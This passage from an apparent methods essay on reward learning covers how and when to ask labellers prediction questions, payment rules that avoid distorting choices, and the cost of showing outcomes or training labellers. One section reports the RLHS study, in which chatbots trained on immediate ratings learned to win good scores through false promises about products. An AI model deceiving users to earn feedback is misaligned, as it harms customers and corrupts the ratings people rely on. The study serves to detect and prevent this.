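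A researcher can limit prediction questions to the comparisons where beliefs matter by calculating the reward under each plausible belief and asking for a prediction only if the results would lead the robot to take different routes. However, labellers may take the question as a warning if it appears only in scenes with cliffs, so it should sometimes appear in harmless scenes too.

A program can also choose between comparisons and predictions as it goes along. *Beyond Labels* (2026) measures how many seconds people take to answer a query, and selects queries by expected information gain per second. If a comparison would provide 0.2 bits in 30 seconds and a prediction 0.5 bits in 20 seconds, the prediction would provide nearly four times as much information per second. Once a few answers have made the belief clear, another prediction might provide only 0.1 bits, and the program should return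 to comparisons.

### When to ask

Asking before the comparisons records what labellers believed when they arrived, but it may make them think about falls for the whole session or try to choose consistently with their predictions. Asking between comparisons records their beliefs closest to the moment of choice, but it can affect every later comparison. Asking afterwards keeps the questions from influencing the preferences, but by then labellers may be tired, may have learned from the clips, or may adjust their answers to justify their choices.

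It is usually best to ask the prediction questions after the preference comparisons, because asking them first could change the labellers' preferences, and the researcher can't undo that. A few randomly chosen labellers can also answer at the start, to show whether beliefs drift during the session. If beliefs do drift, the researcher can divide the comparisons into blocks and ask the questions at the end of each block.

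The effect of prediction questions on preferences probably varies with the task. In Rutström and Wilcox's game in *Stated versus inferred beliefs*, asking for predictions affected only the player whose own payments were very unequal. A labeller who compares a short delay with a disastrous fall is in a similar position, because the outcomes differ greatly in severity. Prediction questions can also remind people of a moral rule. *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, a trial completed in September 2025, varied the timing and content of such questions to test whether forecasting other people's behaviour makes people less selfish.

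To measure the effect, the researcher can randomly assign some labellers to answer prediction queries only after finishing all their comparisons. Until then, these labellers should get unrelated questions of the same length, so that both groups have the same breaks and workload.

A study with small groups could easily miss all but large effects. Suppose the share of choices for the inland road varies between labellers with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 25 people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 15 × √(2/25), or 4.2 points. The researcher would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points. A shift of that size, from 73% to 85%, would raise the inferred product of risk and penalty from 3 to about 3.7.

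In a better test, the researcher collects half of each labeller's comparisons before anyone makes a prediction, then gives prediction queries to a random half of the labellers and compares how the two groups' choices change. If labellers' shares in the first and second halves of their comparisons normally have a correlation of 0.8, the researcher can detect a difference of about 7 points with the same 50 labellers.

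### Paying for predictions without changing the choice

Payment can distort choices even if the question itself does not. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study questions about a choice the person has just made, such as "How likely is it that your answer was right?"

Suppose a test question has three possible answers, and a person thinks A and B are equally likely and knows that C is wrong. The right answer pays $2, and a quadratic scoring rule with a $10 prize pays for predicting whether the chosen answer is right. Choosing A earns an average of $1 for the answer and $7.50 for the prediction, or $8.50 in total. Choosing C earns nothing for the answer but $10 for predicting with certainty that it is wrong, so the person earns more by giving an answer they know is wrong. Tossing a coin to decide which task to pay for doesn't help, because it halves both totals.

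Preference studies can create the same problem. If Ben gets a flat fee for choosing a road and a scoring-rule payment for predicting whether the robot will fall on the road he chose, he expects $7.90 for the cliff path and $10 for the inland road, where he is sure it won't fall. He therefore has a $2.10 incentive to choose the inland road, whichever road he prefers.

Pęski and Stewart identify the questions for which a researcher can reward honesty without this side effect. Let u(a,θ) be the payment for choosing a when the unknown outcome is θ. It is always possible to pay safely for a person's expectation of

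X(a,θ) = u(a,θ) + d(θ)

or a rescaled version of it, where d is any amount that depends on the outcome but not on the choice. Because the choice cannot affect d, whatever maximizes the expected payment also maximizes X. Questions of this kind include "How much do you expect to earn from your choice?" and "What would you pay to swap it for the best one?" The payment can use a version of the list of choices. In the three-answer test, that list pays more on average when the person chooses an answer they think is likely to be right, so it removes the reason to choose C.

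It is riskier to ask how likely a choice is to have been the best one. Ana is right to prefer the inland road, but 95% of the time the robot would not have fallen and the cliff path would have been quicker. A payment that rose with her confidence would encourage her to choose the cliff path. Pęski and Stewart prove that in many problems with more options, no payment scheme can fix this.

Reward learning researchers can often avoid the issue by asking about a fixed scene or about every option, as Bellemare and colleagues did with their eight offers. If Ben predicts what would happen on both roads, his choice of road no longer determines which prediction earns him money. The researcher can then pay him at random for either his choice or a prediction. Together, these steps remove the financial reason to choose differently, though the questions can still draw his attention to the risk. Asking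 about both roads doubles the number of predictions, but 20 answers still add only 4% to a session of 300 comparisons.

### Making the belief unnecessary or correct

The researcher could instead spend the money on showing labellers what happens or teaching them how the system works.

| What the money buys | Added time per labeller | Added pay for 50 labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 predictions | 3 min 20 s | $42 |
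| A briefing on how often the robot succeeds | 2 min | $25 |
| A training session | 15 min | $188 |
| 10 more seconds at the end of every clip, to show the outcome | 1 h 40 min | $1,250 |

Showing people outcomes is especially useful when the system can influence what they expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots that had information on which products met a customer's needs. If customers rate a chatbot before they discover what they have bought, it can earn good ratings by making false promises. The researchers instead simulated the purchase and its outcome before collecting feedback, which takes a lot of extra work.

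They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given in hindsight. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

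| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well at first, so no one could have told from their immediate ratings which one was misleading them. But the training feedback came from a language model rather than people. In a separate check, 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time.

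The simulated outcomes do not have to be perfect. The simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales pitch, so exaggerating cannot improve the outcome. In another test, simulated customers had an average utility of −0.71 when the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, 0.18 when a large language model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller model did. But the hindsight feedback covered only the product the customer bought, and in one case the trained chatbot did not mention the alternatives.

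Liang and colleagues also calculate how much of the future people need to see. If a clip shows N further steps, the part that remains hidden can change the difference in value between two behaviours by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when people see no further steps, 1.1 when they see 20, and 0.13 when they see 40. A researcher can use the formula to decide when a longer clip isn't worth the labellers' time.

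Rare outcomes are harder to show. Ten random trips along a path with a 5% risk of a fall will include no falls 60% of the time, and viewers may conclude that the robot never falls. Telling them that 5 of the last 100 trips ended in a fall is more informative. A briefing like this can also correct beliefs about the robot's abilities. Dandekar found that these beliefs influence preferences and respond to simple interventions. The briefing will mislead viewers if the robot's record comes from easier conditions or an older version.

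Training people takes longer, and its results are mixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, everyone learned the game's dynamics by driving a vehicle around practice maps. Some people were also taught to judge a path by its total reward, or by its regret. The extra lesson doubled the length of the study, so the pay rose to $7.50. With ten people in each group, both lessons moved preferences significantly towards the rule people were taught. The regret lesson improved the rewards learned from those preferences, but the total-reward lesson made them worse, which the researchers attribute to an identification problem.

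When other groups learned a rule in the driving game and then judged paths in a new game, only learning the total-reward rule significantly changed their preferences. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game exhausted people. Those who had learned the regret rule reported more trouble concentrating.

Changing the question takes almost no extra effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly but significantly towards judging paths by total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how closely they followed the regret rule. Neither change would correct a mistaken belief about the dynamics.

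Even after the practice maps, many people failed the researchers' test of how the game worked. One question was what happens when the vehicle runs into a house (it uses fuel and stays where it is). This is a prediction query, and the researchers used it to help decide whose data to discard. A project that trains its labellers can use such questions to find out who needs another lesson, or to account for mistaken beliefs when interpreting their preferences.
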